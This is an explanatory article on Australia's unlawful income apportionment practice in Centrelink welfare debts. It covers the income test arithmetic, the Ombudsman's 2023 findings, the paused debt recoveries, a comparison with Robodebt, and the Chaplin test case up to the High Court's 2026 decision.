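# Income apportionment: the unlawful calculation behind millions of Australian welfare debts

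## How income apportionment worked and how it became public

Income apportionment was a way of counting wages when working out welfare payments in Australia. Staff at the national benefits agency took the total on a payslip, spread it evenly over the days the payslip covered, and counted each day's share in the payment fortnight that day fell in. The practice went back to at least the early 1990s and affected entitlements up to 6 December 2020. Social security law did not generally permit it, and the agency raised debts based on the results.

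Services Australia, which was the Department of Human Services until February 2020, pays welfare benefits and raises debts under the Centrelink name. The Department of Social Services (DSS) is responsible for the law and the policy. Its Secretary has the legal power to decide how much a person should get, which officials exercise by delegation. Centrelink generally calculates payments over 14 days, a period known as a Centrelink fortnight, or an "instalment period" in the statutes.

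### The income test and how a debt arises

Income-support payments shrink as a person's other income grows. Klapdor (2020), in *Bills Digest No. 85, 2019–20*, a briefing for members of the federal parliament, sets out the income test for Newstart Allowance, then the main unemployment payment. A single recipient without children could have up to $104 of pre-tax income a fortnight, known as the free area, without losing any of the payment. Each dollar between $104 and $254 reduced the payment by 50 cents, and each dollar above $254 reduced it by 60 cents. The payment reached zero at $1,075.34, known as the cut-out. JobSeeker Payment replaced Newstart on 20 March 2020 and used the same test, while youth payments and pensions had their own thresholds.

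If Centrelink pays someone more than the test allows, the excess is a debt to the Commonwealth. The High Court of Australia explained in *Chaplin v Secretary, Department of Social Services* (2026) that the debt arises automatically under section 1223(1) of the Social Security Act 1991, and that its amount is the difference between what Centrelink paid for the fortnight and what was payable under the Act. The Secretary must then send a notice giving the reason for the debt and the amount outstanding, which is due 28 days later. Centrelink can recover the money by deducting it from later payments, and the Commonwealth can sue for it.

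Before sending a debt notice, the Secretary must form a reasonable opinion about the debt, based on the available information and a correct understanding of the law. An official who counts income in the wrong fortnight may demand the wrong sum from a person who owes something, or demand money from a person who owes nothing.

### The rule before 7 December 2020

Until that date, staff had to count ordinary income "in the fortnight in which it is first earned, derived or received". According to the High Court, people earn income when they become legally entitled to it through work, derive it when the entitlement comes from another source, and receive it when the money arrives. Wage earners are usually paid after they do the work, so staff had to count their wages in the fortnight of the work.

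Every fortnight, recipients therefore had to add up the gross pay for shifts they had just finished, often before their employer had issued a payslip. The DSS policy guide, which Klapdor quotes, explains that counting wages only on receipt would favour people who could delay being paid until the income reduced their benefit less. But the rule was hard to follow. A minister told parliament that there had been 15 million corrections to recently reported earnings in 2017 alone. The Australian Council of Social Service, a welfare peak body, had complained as early as 2001 that Centrelink immediately cut payments for wages that might take two to six weeks to arrive.

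Parliament added section 1073B to the Act in 2003, along with Working Credit, a scheme that let people build up credits in fortnights when they had little income and use them to exempt later earnings from the income test. The scheme used daily income figures, which were calculated under section 1073B. The Federal Register of Legislation's *Social Security Act 1991* (2017) shows that the section covers employment income that a person earns, derives or receives during "a particular instalment period". Staff were to divide that total by the number of days in the period. Someone who earned $210 in one Centrelink fortnight therefore had an income of $15 a day for those 14 days only. The neighbouring section, 1073A, let the Secretary spread certain lump sums paid to pensioners over as long as 52 weeks. Parliament therefore knew how to authorise spreading income across fortnights, but section 1073B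 does not authorise it.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman is an independent office that investigates complaints about federal agencies and can open its own investigations. Its head, Anderson (2023), accepted in *Lessons in lawfulness* that staff could lawfully spread wages across fortnights for people who worked regular hours for regular pay. Spreading was unlawful where income was not dependably regular. This distinction disadvantaged casual workers, whose pay was already the hardest to assign to a particular fortnight.

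It was hard to work out how much a person had earned in each Centrelink fortnight, for two reasons. Many payslips gave a total without the days or hours worked, or without the different hourly rates. Pay periods also often didn't line up with Centrelink fortnights. Kyrou (2024), writing as president of the tribunal that reviews welfare decisions, called this mismatch "not unusual" in *Notice of Systemic Issue No 1 of 2024*. A payslip for two weeks' work might cover the end of one Centrelink fortnight and the start of the next without showing how much was earned in each. Staff could ask the worker or the employer for more detail, or they could divide the total by the number of days in the pay period.

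The *Resolution Approach to Income Apportionment*, the Department of Social Services' (DSS) analysis of options for dealing with the problem, describes the second course as a practical solution that rested on a genuine misunderstanding of the Act. That is plausible, but it looks like a later reconstruction, because DSS officials had told a Senate committee in November 2024 that the department had not established when or why the practice began.

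### Why moving income changes the payment

Anderson illustrates the method with an imaginary casual worker on JobSeeker Payment over two Centrelink fortnights, or 28 days. The worker's only earnings are $1,400, shown on a payslip for days 8 to 21, which are the second week of the first fortnight and the first week of the second. The worker earned $1,120 of the $1,400 from shifts in the first fortnight and $280 from shifts in the second, but the payslip gives only the total.

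The lawful calculation counts each sum in the fortnight when the work was done. Spread over 14 days, $1,120 is $80 a day and $280 is $20 a day. Under apportionment, staff divided the $1,400 by the payslip's 14 days, which gave $100 a day. Seven of those days fell in each Centrelink fortnight, so staff counted $700 in each, or $50 a day over the full fortnight.

Anderson does not turn these sums into benefit payments, but the early-2020 test for a single person without children makes it easy to do. A person at the cut-out of $1,075.34 loses $567.80, so that must be the full payment. Leaving Working Credit aside, the results are these:

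| | First fortnight | Second fortnight | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income counted when earned | $1,120.00 | $280.00 | $1,400.00 |
| Payment due | $0.00 | $477.20 | $477.20 |
| Income under apportionment | $700.00 | $700.00 | $1,400.00 |
| Payment due | $225.20 | $225.20 | $450.40 |

If the worker had reported every shift correctly and Centrelink had paid the correct amount, $477.20, a later review using apportionment would still find an underpayment of $225.20 in the first fortnight and an overpayment of $252.00 in the second. The worker would appear to owe $26.80.

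All of that $26.80 comes from the cut-out, the income at which the payment reaches zero. In the first fortnight the worker earned $44.66 more than the cut-out, and this excess did not reduce the payment because it was already zero. Apportionment moved the $44.66 into a fortnight where each dollar of income reduced the payment by 60 cents.

At lower incomes the effect reverses. Someone who earns $400 in one fortnight and nothing in the next loses $162.60 of benefit under the lawful rule. If the same pay is spread as $200 and $200, the loss is $48 in each fortnight, or $96 in all, because the second fortnight's free area, otherwise unused, now exempts part of the wages. Apportionment then favours the recipient by $66.60. If income in both fortnights stays between $254 and the cut-out, as when $300 and $500 become $400 and $400, the total loss does not change. Real cases were more complicated,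 since shifting income also altered the credits a person could build up. But the direction of the error depended on the pattern of work, and nobody could determine it from the payslip.

The Parliamentary Library's *Social Security and Other Legislation Amendment (Technical Changes No. 2) Bill 2025* (2025), a briefing on the legislation that eventually dealt with income apportionment, adapts Anderson's scenario using different earnings and the payment settings of 20 March 2020, including supplements. Its hypothetical recipient was due $526.50 over two fortnights based on the earnings as reported, but only $463.80 based on apportioned earnings. A review using apportionment would therefore have calculated an overpayment of $62.70, though the recipient had done nothing wrong. This is a small sum for one pair of fortnights, but Anderson points out that such sums could build up over time for people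 who depended on the benefit, and that a supposed overpayment could lead to debt recovery or even a referral for prosecution.

### How the practice ended

Parliament unintentionally ended income apportionment when an amending Act changed the rule on wages from 7 December 2020. Centrelink now assesses wages by the fortnight in which the employer pays them, not the fortnight in which the employee earns them. The same Act repealed the old section 1073B. According to a draft explanatory memorandum from the Department of Social Services (2020), staff treat wages as received from the start of the fortnight of payment, then spread them forward over a set number of days. Centrelink can therefore still spread wages across several fortnights, but now has statutory authority to do so.

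The change was meant to make reporting easier and save money. The government had announced it in the 2019–20 budget, expecting fewer overpayments to save $2.1 billion over five years. The bill reached parliament on 6 February 2020, more than eight months before the agencies, by their own account, knew there was a problem with apportionment. This timing supports DSS's description of the amendment as unrelated. The old law still applied to entitlements before 7 December 2020, and Services Australia continued raising debts for that period until mid-2021.

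### From a senator's questions to a public finding

On 29 October 2020, Rex Patrick, then a senator, asked Services Australia whether its way of apportioning income was lawful. He asked at Senate Estimates, the hearings in which senators question officials about the running of government. *Guardian Australia* reported in November 2020 that tribunal rulings had cast doubt on the agency's methods, and covered the subject again in March 2021.

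By then the Administrative Appeals Tribunal (AAT), which reviewed welfare decisions until October 2024, had begun to rule on the issue. In February 2021 it found fault with how Services Australia was applying section 1073B and sent two debts back for recalculation. According to the Department of Social Services, between February and April 2021 the AAT told the agency in several decisions to find out what the person had earned each day, but in several others it upheld debts based on apportionment. The agencies sought outside legal advice in March 2021. At about the same time, people began complaining to the Ombudsman that reviews of their debts had stalled. Services Australia answered the Ombudsman's inquiries about these complaints without mentioning the legal problem behind them.

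It did not offer the Ombudsman a briefing until January 2023. At the briefing on 17 February, Services Australia and DSS disclosed that they had paused about 13,000 debt review requests and identified about 87,000 further potential debts that the problem might affect. Anderson opened an investigation on his own initiative on 14 March, using powers that make it an offence to withhold information without a reasonable excuse. He finished in July and gave his full report only to the agencies and their ministers because it discussed confidential legal advice. On 2 August 2023, he published a statement of the findings instead.

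The central finding was that Services Australia and its predecessor had spread employment income over two or more Centrelink fortnights where social security law did not permit it, from at least 2003 until the law changed. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's press release of the same day, *Ombudsman's Investigation* (2023), said the agencies' practices "misinterpreted and unlawfully applied" the Act. Anderson also criticised the agencies' delay, and distinguished the affair from Robodebt, the earlier scheme that raised debts from averaged annual income. An ombudsman cannot settle a question of law as a court can, but both agencies accepted that what they had done was unlawful. The lawful way to redo the calculations remained in dispute. Two years later, the Federal Court of Australia took it as given in *Chaplin v Secretary, Department of Social Services* (2025) that the old Act "did not provide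 for apportioning income".

In August 2023, the public learned that an official investigator had found income apportionment unlawful and that the government agreed. *Miscalculation*, a short article by Klapdor for the Parliamentary Library, gives the same date. Newspapers had reported doubts about the practice in November 2020. The AAT heard a test case on recalculating the debts in 2024.

Some early coverage went further than the evidence. Osborne began *Welfare debts miscalculated by federal departments*, a report for the news agency AAP, by stating that as many as 100,000 debts "were miscalculated". That figure combined the 13,000 paused reviews with the 87,000 potential debts, and nobody had yet checked how many of them were wrong. Anderson also warned that more people might be affected, and later official estimates ran into the millions of debts.

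The starting date has also changed. Anderson's date of "at least 2003" reflects the provision he examined, section 1073B, which did not exist before then. In November 2024 DSS officials told the Senate committee that the unlawful use of apportionment went back to at least 1991. According to the Parliamentary Library, the legal basis for the earlier date is that spreading pay across fortnights was also inconsistent with the rate calculators (the step-by-step formulas for each payment) in the Act from 1 July 1991. Rudge and O'Donovan (2026) are more cautious in *Evidentiary Burdens and the Recovery of Social Security Debts*, writing that DSS accepts that the practice was unlawful from 20 September 2003 but that its status in the twelve years before that remains contested.

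## The agencies' delay, the paused debts and the comparison with Robodebt

Services Australia and DSS learned in October 2020 that income apportionment might be unlawful. For another three years, they kept collecting debts that it may have made inaccurate. Much of what the public knows about the agencies' conduct in that time comes from the Ombudsman's two investigations of 2023. Both were desktop investigations, based on the agencies' written answers, procedures and other documents. The first examined whether the agencies had sought legal advice properly and reached a lawful position. The second, *Accountability in Action* (Anderson, 2023), examined how they were treating people in the meantime, using material they had provided by 29 August 2023.

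### Slow advice and a narrow response

Anderson criticised the agencies' pace, but not their choice of lawyers. They waited five months after the warning in the Senate before seeking outside advice, and he thought they then took unreasonably long to finalise one firm's advice while consulting a second. The lawyers disagreed about how to redo the calculations. Anderson recommended asking the Solicitor-General for a legal opinion or sending the question to the Federal Court through the AAT.

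The agencies agreed to seek the Solicitor-General's advice, but the Solicitor-General declined to give it until the lawyers had tried to settle their differences. The agencies only partially accepted the option of a test case, estimating that it would take up to 24 months. The Federal Court ruled in July 2025, almost exactly 24 months after Anderson finished his first investigation. By the agencies' estimate, a test case begun in early 2021, when AAT decisions already conflicted, could have produced a ruling in 2023.

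The agencies reported the matter to the Office of Legal Services Coordination, the federal office that receives reports of significant legal issues. But they did not tell Anderson's office until 2023, which he found fell short of what he generally expected of a government agency. His office could not give complainants a clear answer and spent time investigating many separate complaints with the same cause.

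He also objected to the General Instructions, DSS's guidance on recalculating the debts. The Secretary has a legal power to review a decision whenever there is "sufficient reason", without waiting for a request. But DSS said in the instructions that it did not expect the Secretary to start reviews of old debts, so in practice staff would recalculate a debt only if the person asked. People who didn't know about the error had no reason to ask. The agencies denied that the instructions restricted anyone's discretion, but agreed to clarify the wording. They accepted in full Anderson's recommendations to share their legal advice with federal prosecutors and to agree on a strategy for criminal cases.

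By the second investigation, the agencies had known of the problem for almost three years and still could not say how many people it had affected or by how much. Checking every file by hand would have been a huge job, as Anderson accepted, but a sample would have been manageable. DSS's Secretary did not ask for a sample of 1,000 to 2,000 debts until July 2023, and neither agency explained how it had chosen that size. According to the documents Anderson received, the work had not begun by 29 August, but the agencies later told him it had begun on 24 August.

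The agencies were unwilling to sample people whom apportionment had underpaid, because the law limits back payments. They were also unwilling to sample debts that the AAT had already decided, because its rulings bound them. Anderson acknowledged these obstacles but pointed out that the government also has discretionary compensation schemes. The agencies had no plan to remedy past errors for these groups or for people who had never asked for a review. Anderson urged them to consider every option, including waiving debts on a large scale.

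Services Australia also communicated poorly. Its telephone guidance prompted staff to describe the problem as a "policy change", or to cite the December 2020 amendment as the reason for recalculating a debt. Anderson called this disingenuous. In one case he examined, the agency had recalculated and reduced a debt. It sent the person a letter with the old and new amounts but did not explain that the first calculation had been unlawful, or even wrong.

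The agencies accepted all eight recommendations in the second report. These covered sampling, a remediation plan, the management of paused reviews, staff procedures, communication (including an apology) and complaints. DSS has since written that the agencies carried out every recommendation in both reports. But the government did not announce a payment scheme until August 2025.

Anderson thought it reasonable to delay recalculations while the law was uncertain, because staff might have had to redo them. Services Australia had planned a small trial restart of reviews in May 2023, but dropped it after his office gave a preliminary view that the legal position needed more work. The legal uncertainty doesn't explain why the agencies failed to prepare a sample, a plan or an honest telephone script while they waited.

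### The pauses and the people waiting

Services Australia introduced the pauses in stages. In July 2021 it stopped raising and reviewing debts that might involve apportionment, though from September it let some urgent reviews proceed. It did not introduce a general pause on recovery until 30 October 2023, five days after Anderson sent both agencies a draft of his second report. The timing suggests the draft may have hastened the decision. On 11 April 2024 the agency added more debts to the recovery pause, as it better understood which ones apportionment might have affected.

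Between 2021 and 2023, a person could be waiting for a review that nobody was working on while Services Australia still pursued the debt. By December 2022 the agency had suspended recovery of 7,341 of the debts under review, and people had already repaid another 2,392. Anderson could not tell whether, or how, the agency was recovering the rest. Until that month, people had to ask the agency to renew each suspension before it expired. About 2,000 of the debts went to private collection agencies, including those of 31 people whose reviews had already been paused. In March 2023 people received an automated text message wrongly saying that collection was about to resume. One complainant said the agency had taken a tax refund during a period when staff had promised not to pursue the debt.

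Services Australia aims to finish a review in 49 days. In September 2023 the apportionment reviews had been waiting an average of 427 days, and one person who complained to the Ombudsman had waited 752 days. A paused debt stays on the person's file, and the Department of Social Services reports that some people found it harder to take up jobs or apply for loans because of one. The department does not know who all of them are, but women make up 63% of everyone with a social security debt, and First Nations people make up 9%, compared with about 4% of the population.

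Official figures for the paused cases vary because they count different things.

| Date | What the figures count | Source |
|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | About 13,000 requests for review, and about 87,000 files that might become debts | Anderson |
| August 2023 | 14,879 requests for review, 6,654 requests for an explanation, and about 87,000 files that might become debts | Anderson |
| November 2024 | 100,360 people with recovery paused, 11,451 people with reviews or appeals paused, and about 90,000 undetermined debts | Klapdor |
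| 2025 | 148,000 debts with recovery paused, 16,000 reviews, 6,000 explanations, and about 87,000 potential overpayments | Department of Social Services |

The totals for 2023, about 100,000 and then about 108,000, count a backlog of files, most of which had no debt raised yet. The later figures include debts that Services Australia had been recovering, and it began to pause all such recoveries only in October 2023. The November 2024 figure of 100,360 counts people, while the 2025 figure of 148,000 counts debts. One person can have several debts, so the difference does not show that the problem grew by half. DSS also uses a rounded total of 160,000 paused "debt activities", which combines recoveries, reviews and explanations, allows for debts in more than one group, and excludes the 87,000 potential overpayments.

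These numbers are much smaller than the 5.5 million potentially affected debts, worth $4.4 billion, that DSS counts in records going back to 1993. People have fully repaid about 97% of those. The debts that remain tend to be large because people usually repay small ones sooner. The 148,000 average $7,880 each, compared with $810 for all potentially affected debts.

### From the second pause to the 2026 restart

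In April 2024 Services Australia restarted a limited number of reviews, explanations and new debts, using the Department of Social Services' (DSS) interpretation of the law. Six months later it stopped again while DSS waited for the outcome of a court appeal against its method, as The Guardian's *Albanese government pauses controversial debt recovery method until appeal resolved* (2024) reported on 26 October. Ray Griggs, then Secretary of DSS, said in a statement that the department wanted to limit the harm to individuals if it lost. People with compelling personal reasons could still ask for a decision. Services Australia's *Addressing income apportionment* says they first had to confirm that they understood the debt might change after the court ruled.

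DSS won the court case in July 2025. Lye, Griggs's successor, announced in *Update Secretary's public statement income apportionment* that assessment would begin again. *The ghost of robodebt* (2025), a University of Sydney commentary on the judgment, says DSS also "swiftly" resumed debt recovery, but Services Australia's own account contradicts this. Its *Information about income apportionment*, updated on 28 May 2026, says the agency would start writing to people with paused debts from June 2026, after Parliament had validated the old calculations, and would restart repayments gradually over the following months. Each person has four weeks from the date of the letter to set up a payment arrangement.

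A later notice, Services Australia's *Centrelink debts and overpayments*, confirms that the letters are going out. Recovery therefore stayed on hold for more than two and a half years. People with eligible debts can apply to the Resolution Scheme until 29 January 2027, but a payment under the scheme does not cancel the debt. The Council of Single Mothers and their Children warns in a fact sheet on the scheme that Services Australia may ask applicants to resume repayments (CSMC, 2026).

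### Prosecutions

Services Australia refers some cases to the Commonwealth Director of Public Prosecutions (CDPP), the federal prosecutor, when it suspects that someone has knowingly taken benefits they weren't entitled to. If the agency used the wrong method, the amount in the charge may be wrong. The CDPP must tell defendants and courts about significant changes of fact, so it needs to know about them. In mid-2023 Anderson found that Services Australia had discussed apportionment with the CDPP but had not handed over all of its legal advice. The agencies replied that they had since done so.

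In August 2023, 69 debts of people whom the agency had referred for prosecution were still before the courts. The agencies had not committed to examining debts from completed prosecutions. In mid-November, three years after the warning, the Commonwealth Director of Public Prosecutions told Services Australia, which had made the calculations, that two people convicted in matters involving apportionment were in custody. Anderson added this to his second report without identifying them. This doesn't mean that either was innocent, since a person can commit fraud and still face an inflated debt.

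Seniors Discount Club's *Unexpected twist in Centrelink saga* quotes the CDPP as saying that the two people's lawyers had been informed, that it was up to each person to obtain legal advice, and that the CDPP would keep reviewing its duty of disclosure. According to Klapdor, by 2025 the government had contacted some of the people whose prosecutions had been affected by income apportionment. Under Services Australia's *Income Apportionment Resolution Scheme*, anyone found guilty of fraud over a debt cannot receive a payment for it.

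### How Robodebt worked

Robodebt was a debt-raising scheme that ran from July 2015 to November 2019. Centrelink used a method called income averaging, in which it took a person's annual income from tax-office data, divided it by the number of fortnights in the year, and assumed that the person had earned the same amount in each. If the result suggested an overpayment, the person had to disprove it. The government wrongly recovered more than $750 million from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily's *Robodebt cases wiped* (2022). A royal commission, a public inquiry with strong legal powers, later investigated the scheme.

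Comparisons with Robodebt began within days of the Ombudsman's first findings. Rick Morton wrote in the *Saturday Paper* in August 2023 that Centrelink had used "the same bad mathematics", in an article partly reproduced by the blog North Coast Voices. The Greens also likened the two methods in *Greens urge Labor to save 100,000 welfare recipients* (2025). Ministers have rejected the comparison from the start. In the Department of Social Services' *Statement on historic income apportionment*, its August 2023 response to the Ombudsman, they agreed that the problem had taken too long to resolve but insisted that it was different from Robodebt.

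Morton has a point about the arithmetic, since both methods spread a total evenly over time. But Robodebt spread a year's income, while income apportionment spread the income from a payslip, which typically covered between a week and a month.

Suppose someone earns $1,000 a week for the first half of a year, then loses the job and spends the second half on Newstart with no earnings. Averaging spreads the $26,000 on record at the tax office evenly across the year's 26 fortnights, which puts $1,000 into each, including the 13 in which the person had no work. Under the early-2020 income test, and leaving aside waiting periods and Working Credit, fortnightly income of $1,000 reduces the payment by $522.60. Over 13 fortnights, this creates an apparent debt of $6,793.80, although the person owes nothing.

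Now suppose the same person's last payslip covers two weeks, but they worked only in the first week, and the second week falls in their first Centrelink fortnight on Newstart. Apportionment moves half of the $1,000 on the payslip into that fortnight and produces a false debt of $222.60. It does not affect the other 12 fortnights, because no payslip covers them. For a casual worker who stays on benefits, the error can recur with every payslip, but it can also be in the worker's favour.

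Centrelink also often raised and recovered Robodebt debts without evidence that they existed, whereas staff who apportioned income had evidence of real wages and were unsure only of the dates. Services Australia says that it spread wages only when it had no other information, but this is hard to reconcile with the AAT decisions of early 2021 that sent cases back for it to look for more. When a payslip was vague, the worker still bore the risk that an official's assumption was wrong, though that risk was much smaller than under Robodebt.

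Robodebt and income apportionment differ more clearly in their use of automation. The government issued many Robodebts with little or no human involvement, whereas Anderson attributes apportionment to decision-makers who misapplied the Act. But human involvement offered little protection when staff had been following the same wrong method for decades.

Anderson was satisfied that the agencies had genuinely misunderstood the law on apportionment. In the Department of Social Services' *Income apportionment Full Court of the Federal Court decision*, ministers repeated in July 2025 that apportionment was a "genuine misinterpretation of the law". Robodebt, by contrast, began and continued without changes to the law that the agencies knew they needed. According to Inside Story, the royal commissioner was preoccupied with exactly who knew that Robodebt was illegal.

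This defence covers the years before October 2020 but is much weaker for the next three, when the agencies had been warned, kept the problem from the Ombudsman and continued to collect the money. Services Australia says on its website that it "took action on income apportionment when concerns were raised". It did stop raising the debts within nine months, but recovery continued until October 2023. This resembles Robodebt. According to Global Government Forum's *Australian court case reveals flaws in ‘robo-debt’ benefits programme*, the government did not acknowledge before the court case that many of the debts were inflated or did not exist.

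Apportionment involves far more debts than Robodebt, but the totals are easy to misread. The University of Sydney commentary treats all of the roughly 5.3 million debts in an earlier official estimate as apportioned, when they are only potentially affected. The $4.4 billion in the later estimate is the full value of the debts, most of which people may really have owed, while Robodebt's $750 million, nearly $2,000 a person, is money that the government should not have taken. In DSS's sample of apportionment debts, the median change after recalculation was less than $100, and about a third of the debts went up.

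The remedies reflect this difference. The government refunded or cancelled the debts it had raised from averaged tax data. In 2026 it was preparing a law to exempt further compensation from tax, and AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* says the change will benefit about 125,000 people. People with apportionment debts can apply for up to $600 per debt and may have to resume repayments.

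Some people were probably affected by both Robodebt and income apportionment. Klapdor explains that staff in the compliance programs behind Robodebt calculated some debts from payslips and bank statements instead of averaged tax data, and many of these calculations probably used apportionment. A person who sent in payslips to avoid averaging may therefore have received a debt that was unlawful for a different reason and was not covered by the refunds for averaged debts.

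## The court case on income with no known earning date

Once the agencies accepted that income apportionment was unlawful, staff needed another way to calculate the same debts. If all the days on a payslip fell in one Centrelink fortnight, or if someone still had a roster, staff could count the wages in the fortnight when the person did the work, as the pre-December 2020 rule required. But sometimes a payslip covered days in two fortnights and nobody could show which days the person had worked, so staff knew how much the person had been paid, and when, but not when the person had earned it.

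The agencies' lawyers disagreed about what to do with this income. According to Kyrou, from about mid-2022 the Secretary of DSS thought staff should count it in the fortnight when the person received it, even if they knew the person had not earned it then. Rudge and O'Donovan call this the receipt method. Anderson warned in 2023 that DSS's instructions for recalculating debts were open to legal challenge because the AAT had not examined them in any detail. The agencies let the lawyers keep talking and watched the AAT's caseload for a suitable test case, rather than refer the question to the Federal Court at once.

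### Matthew Chaplin's debt

Centrelink paid Matthew Chaplin $2,804.02 in Youth Allowance, a payment for students and other young people, from July 2014 to June 2015. He also worked casual shifts at a grocery store, with no fixed days or hours. Each Thursday his employer paid him for the previous week's work, Monday to Sunday. His payslips showed his total hours but not which days he worked.

Centrelink had told Chaplin to report his gross pay for the work he did in each Centrelink fortnight. He reported the net pay on his last two payslips instead. For the fortnight ending 15 October 2014, for example, he reported $1,104.50, but his payslips showed gross earnings of $1,406.46. Nobody suggested that he did this to get money he wasn't entitled to, and the AAT was satisfied that he did not.

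The tax office alerted Centrelink to the difference in April 2019. Chaplin sent in his payslips, and on 1 October Centrelink issued a notice for $911.98, calculated by apportionment. In his written argument to the High Court, *Appellant's Submissions*, Chaplin (2025) notes that this was not a Robodebt. Tax-office data prompted the check, but staff worked out the debt from the payslips.

An internal reviewer upheld the debt, and in May 2023 Chaplin applied to the AAT. The member who heard the case in January 2024 found that apportionment was lawful as a way of establishing facts and that the receipt method was unlawful. The government took the opposite position on both points. The Secretary sought a second review, and Chaplin, who now had pro bono lawyers, agreed with the Secretary and the AAT to make it the test case.

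Rudge and O'Donovan call Chaplin's an imperfect test case because he had underreported his income. Judges may be less willing to leave income out of a calculation when they know the person underreported it. In official sampling, apportionment appeared in 399 of 420 recalculations, regardless of how accurately people had reported their income.

### One payslip and three calculations

Chaplin's Centrelink fortnights began on a Thursday, so every second pay week was split between two fortnights. The High Court of Australia used one such week as its example. On Thursday 14 August 2014, Chaplin received $473.55 for work between Monday 4 and Sunday 10 August. A new Centrelink fortnight began on Thursday 7 August. He might have worked all the hours in the first fortnight, all of them in the second, or some in each.

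The Secretary counted the whole $473.55 in the fortnight of 7 to 20 August, because Chaplin received it then. Chaplin argued that staff could not count it in that fortnight or the one before. Apportionment would have put three-sevenths, or $202.95, in the earlier fortnight and four-sevenths, or $270.60, in the later one.

The first AAT decision, which the Full Federal Court quotes, also gives his pay for the next two weeks. He earned $586.54 from 11 to 17 August, entirely within the same Centrelink fortnight, and $364.72 from 18 to 24 August, another split week, for which payday was 28 August. If nothing on the payslips revealed the days he worked in the split weeks, the income for the fortnight of 7 to 20 August comes out as follows:

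| Method | From 4–10 August | From 11–17 August | From 18–24 August | Income counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secretary (receipt) | $473.55 | $586.54 | $0.00 | $1,060.09 |
| Chaplin | $0.00 | $586.54 | $0.00 | $586.54 |
| Apportionment | $270.60 | $586.54 | $156.31 | $1,013.45 |

The receipt method moves all the pay from a split week into the later fortnight. Each fortnight therefore gains some income at its start and loses some at its end, and its total is often close to the apportioned total. When the Secretary recalculated Chaplin's whole debt this way, it fell by $105.82, to $806.16. Chaplin's method would have left out the pay from nearly half his working weeks, except where penalty rates or other details showed which days he had worked.

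Chaplin denied that this meant ignoring income. His lawyers argued that the government could claim a debt only by showing that he was not entitled to a particular fortnight's payment, and that it could not show this without knowing what he had earned in that fortnight.

### The tribunal's Sunday rule and the Federal Court

A three-member AAT panel led by Kyrou rejected both sides' interpretations on 28 August 2024. It held that people earn wages when they become legally entitled to them, and inferred that Chaplin became entitled to each week's wages on the Sunday that ended the pay week. The missing dates therefore no longer mattered. Since 10 August fell in the later fortnight, all of the $473.55 belonged to that fortnight.

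The panel calculated a debt of $806.16, the same as the Secretary's figure. In each of Chaplin's split weeks, the Sunday and the following Thursday's payday both fell in the later fortnight, so both methods assigned the income to that fortnight.

The panel nevertheless said that the Act "does not permit the Secretary to apply his preferred construction". DSS kept using his construction for the few people whose cases went ahead during Chaplin's appeal. Kyrou accepted that the Secretary had acted in good faith, but in December 2024 he asked the Administrative Review Council, an advisory body, to examine whether an agency should follow a tribunal's interpretation until someone overturns it. Rudge and O'Donovan point out that a tribunal's view of the law, unlike a court's, does not bind the government.

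Neither side defended the Sunday rule in the Federal Court, and all three judges rejected it on 15 July 2025. They held that a casual employee usually earns wages on completing each hour, day or shift, no matter when the employer adds up the pay. But two of the judges, Thawley and Hespe, dismissed the appeal because they thought $806.16 was still the only reasonable result.

Thawley and Hespe relied on the general instruction at the start of the income test, which required staff to work out a person's income for each fortnight, applying more specific rules "where appropriate". One of those rules was to count income when the person "first earned, derived or received" it. Thawley and Hespe agreed with Chaplin that staff could not apply this rule without knowing the fortnight in which the person earned the income. They held that staff should then go back to the general instruction and could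 count the income when the person received it. Otherwise, they reasoned, staff would have to settle on an entitlement they knew to be wrong.

They also considered people who were still claiming benefits and could not show when they had worked. Chaplin's reading could harm some of these people, although it was meant to protect them, because staff who could not use the payday might have to assume the least favourable dates or might be unable to approve any payment.

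Rudge and O'Donovan also criticise the judgment's use of private-law cases in which courts made it easier for people to prove a loss when the other side's wrongdoing had made proof difficult. Chaplin's reporting error did not cause the loss of his timesheets, and the government had the power to demand records from his employer. It did not formally do so until February 2024, more than eight years after his last payment. In its *First Respondent's Submissions* (2026), the Department of Social Services blames Chaplin's three-year wait before going to the AAT, and disputes that the timesheets were already gone by April 2019. Yet according to the Federal Court, the employer told Chaplin that year, when he was gathering his records, that it no longer had them.

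### Justice Kennett's "single correct answer"

The third judge, Kennett, dissented. He started from the principle that a welfare debt arises automatically, so both what Centrelink paid and what the person was entitled to must be definite sums. He concluded that there must be a "single correct answer" to what a person was entitled to, fixed when the fortnight ends. Losing a timesheet may make that answer impossible to prove but cannot change it.

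Under the receipt method, losing a timesheet can change a person's entitlement. Suppose Chaplin worked all the hours for his $473.55 between 4 and 6 August. The money counts in the earlier fortnight while the timesheet exists but in the later one once it is lost, which may change his entitlement in both. Someone whom Centrelink had paid correctly could end up with a debt just by losing the paperwork.

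Kennett also thought the receipt method contradicted the word "first" in the Act. People usually earn wages before they receive them, so counting wages on receipt when they were known to have been earned earlier was "directly contrary to the statutory instruction". The method also would not help in the rare case where the date of receipt was missing too.

In Kennett's view, people who claim a benefit must persuade officials that they are entitled to it, but officials who want the money back must be satisfied that the person was overpaid. If the dispute reached a court, the Secretary would have to prove the overpayment, so Kennett thought officials should not demand a sum they could not expect to prove.

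To the objection that Chaplin would gain from his own mistake, Kennett replied that the government might still recover something by considering neighbouring fortnights together. For example, Centrelink might have overpaid Chaplin by $60 across two fortnights if he did the work in the first, by $40 if he did it in the second, and by an amount in between if he worked in both. The Secretary could then prove a debt of at least $40 without knowing the dates. The government would lose only the part it could not prove, which Kennett saw as a consequence of Parliament's decision to make these debts arise automatically.

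### The High Court's answer

On 6 November 2025, seven judges of the High Court of Australia gave Chaplin permission to appeal in a short order, *Chaplin v Secretary, Department of Social Services & Anor*. Parliament changed the law a month later. The department argued that even if Chaplin won, the tribunal would have to recalculate his debt using a new statutory method, but Rudge and O'Donovan thought that a complete win would require the tribunal to reduce the debt to zero.

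Five judges heard the appeal in April 2026 and unanimously dismissed it on 17 June. They reached the same result as Thawley and Hespe without relying on the general instruction. They held that the "first earned, derived or received" rule itself required staff to count income in the fortnight of the earliest of those events that staff could establish from the available material. Nobody could establish when Chaplin had earned the $473.55, but he had received it on 14 August, so staff had to count it in the fortnight that included that date.

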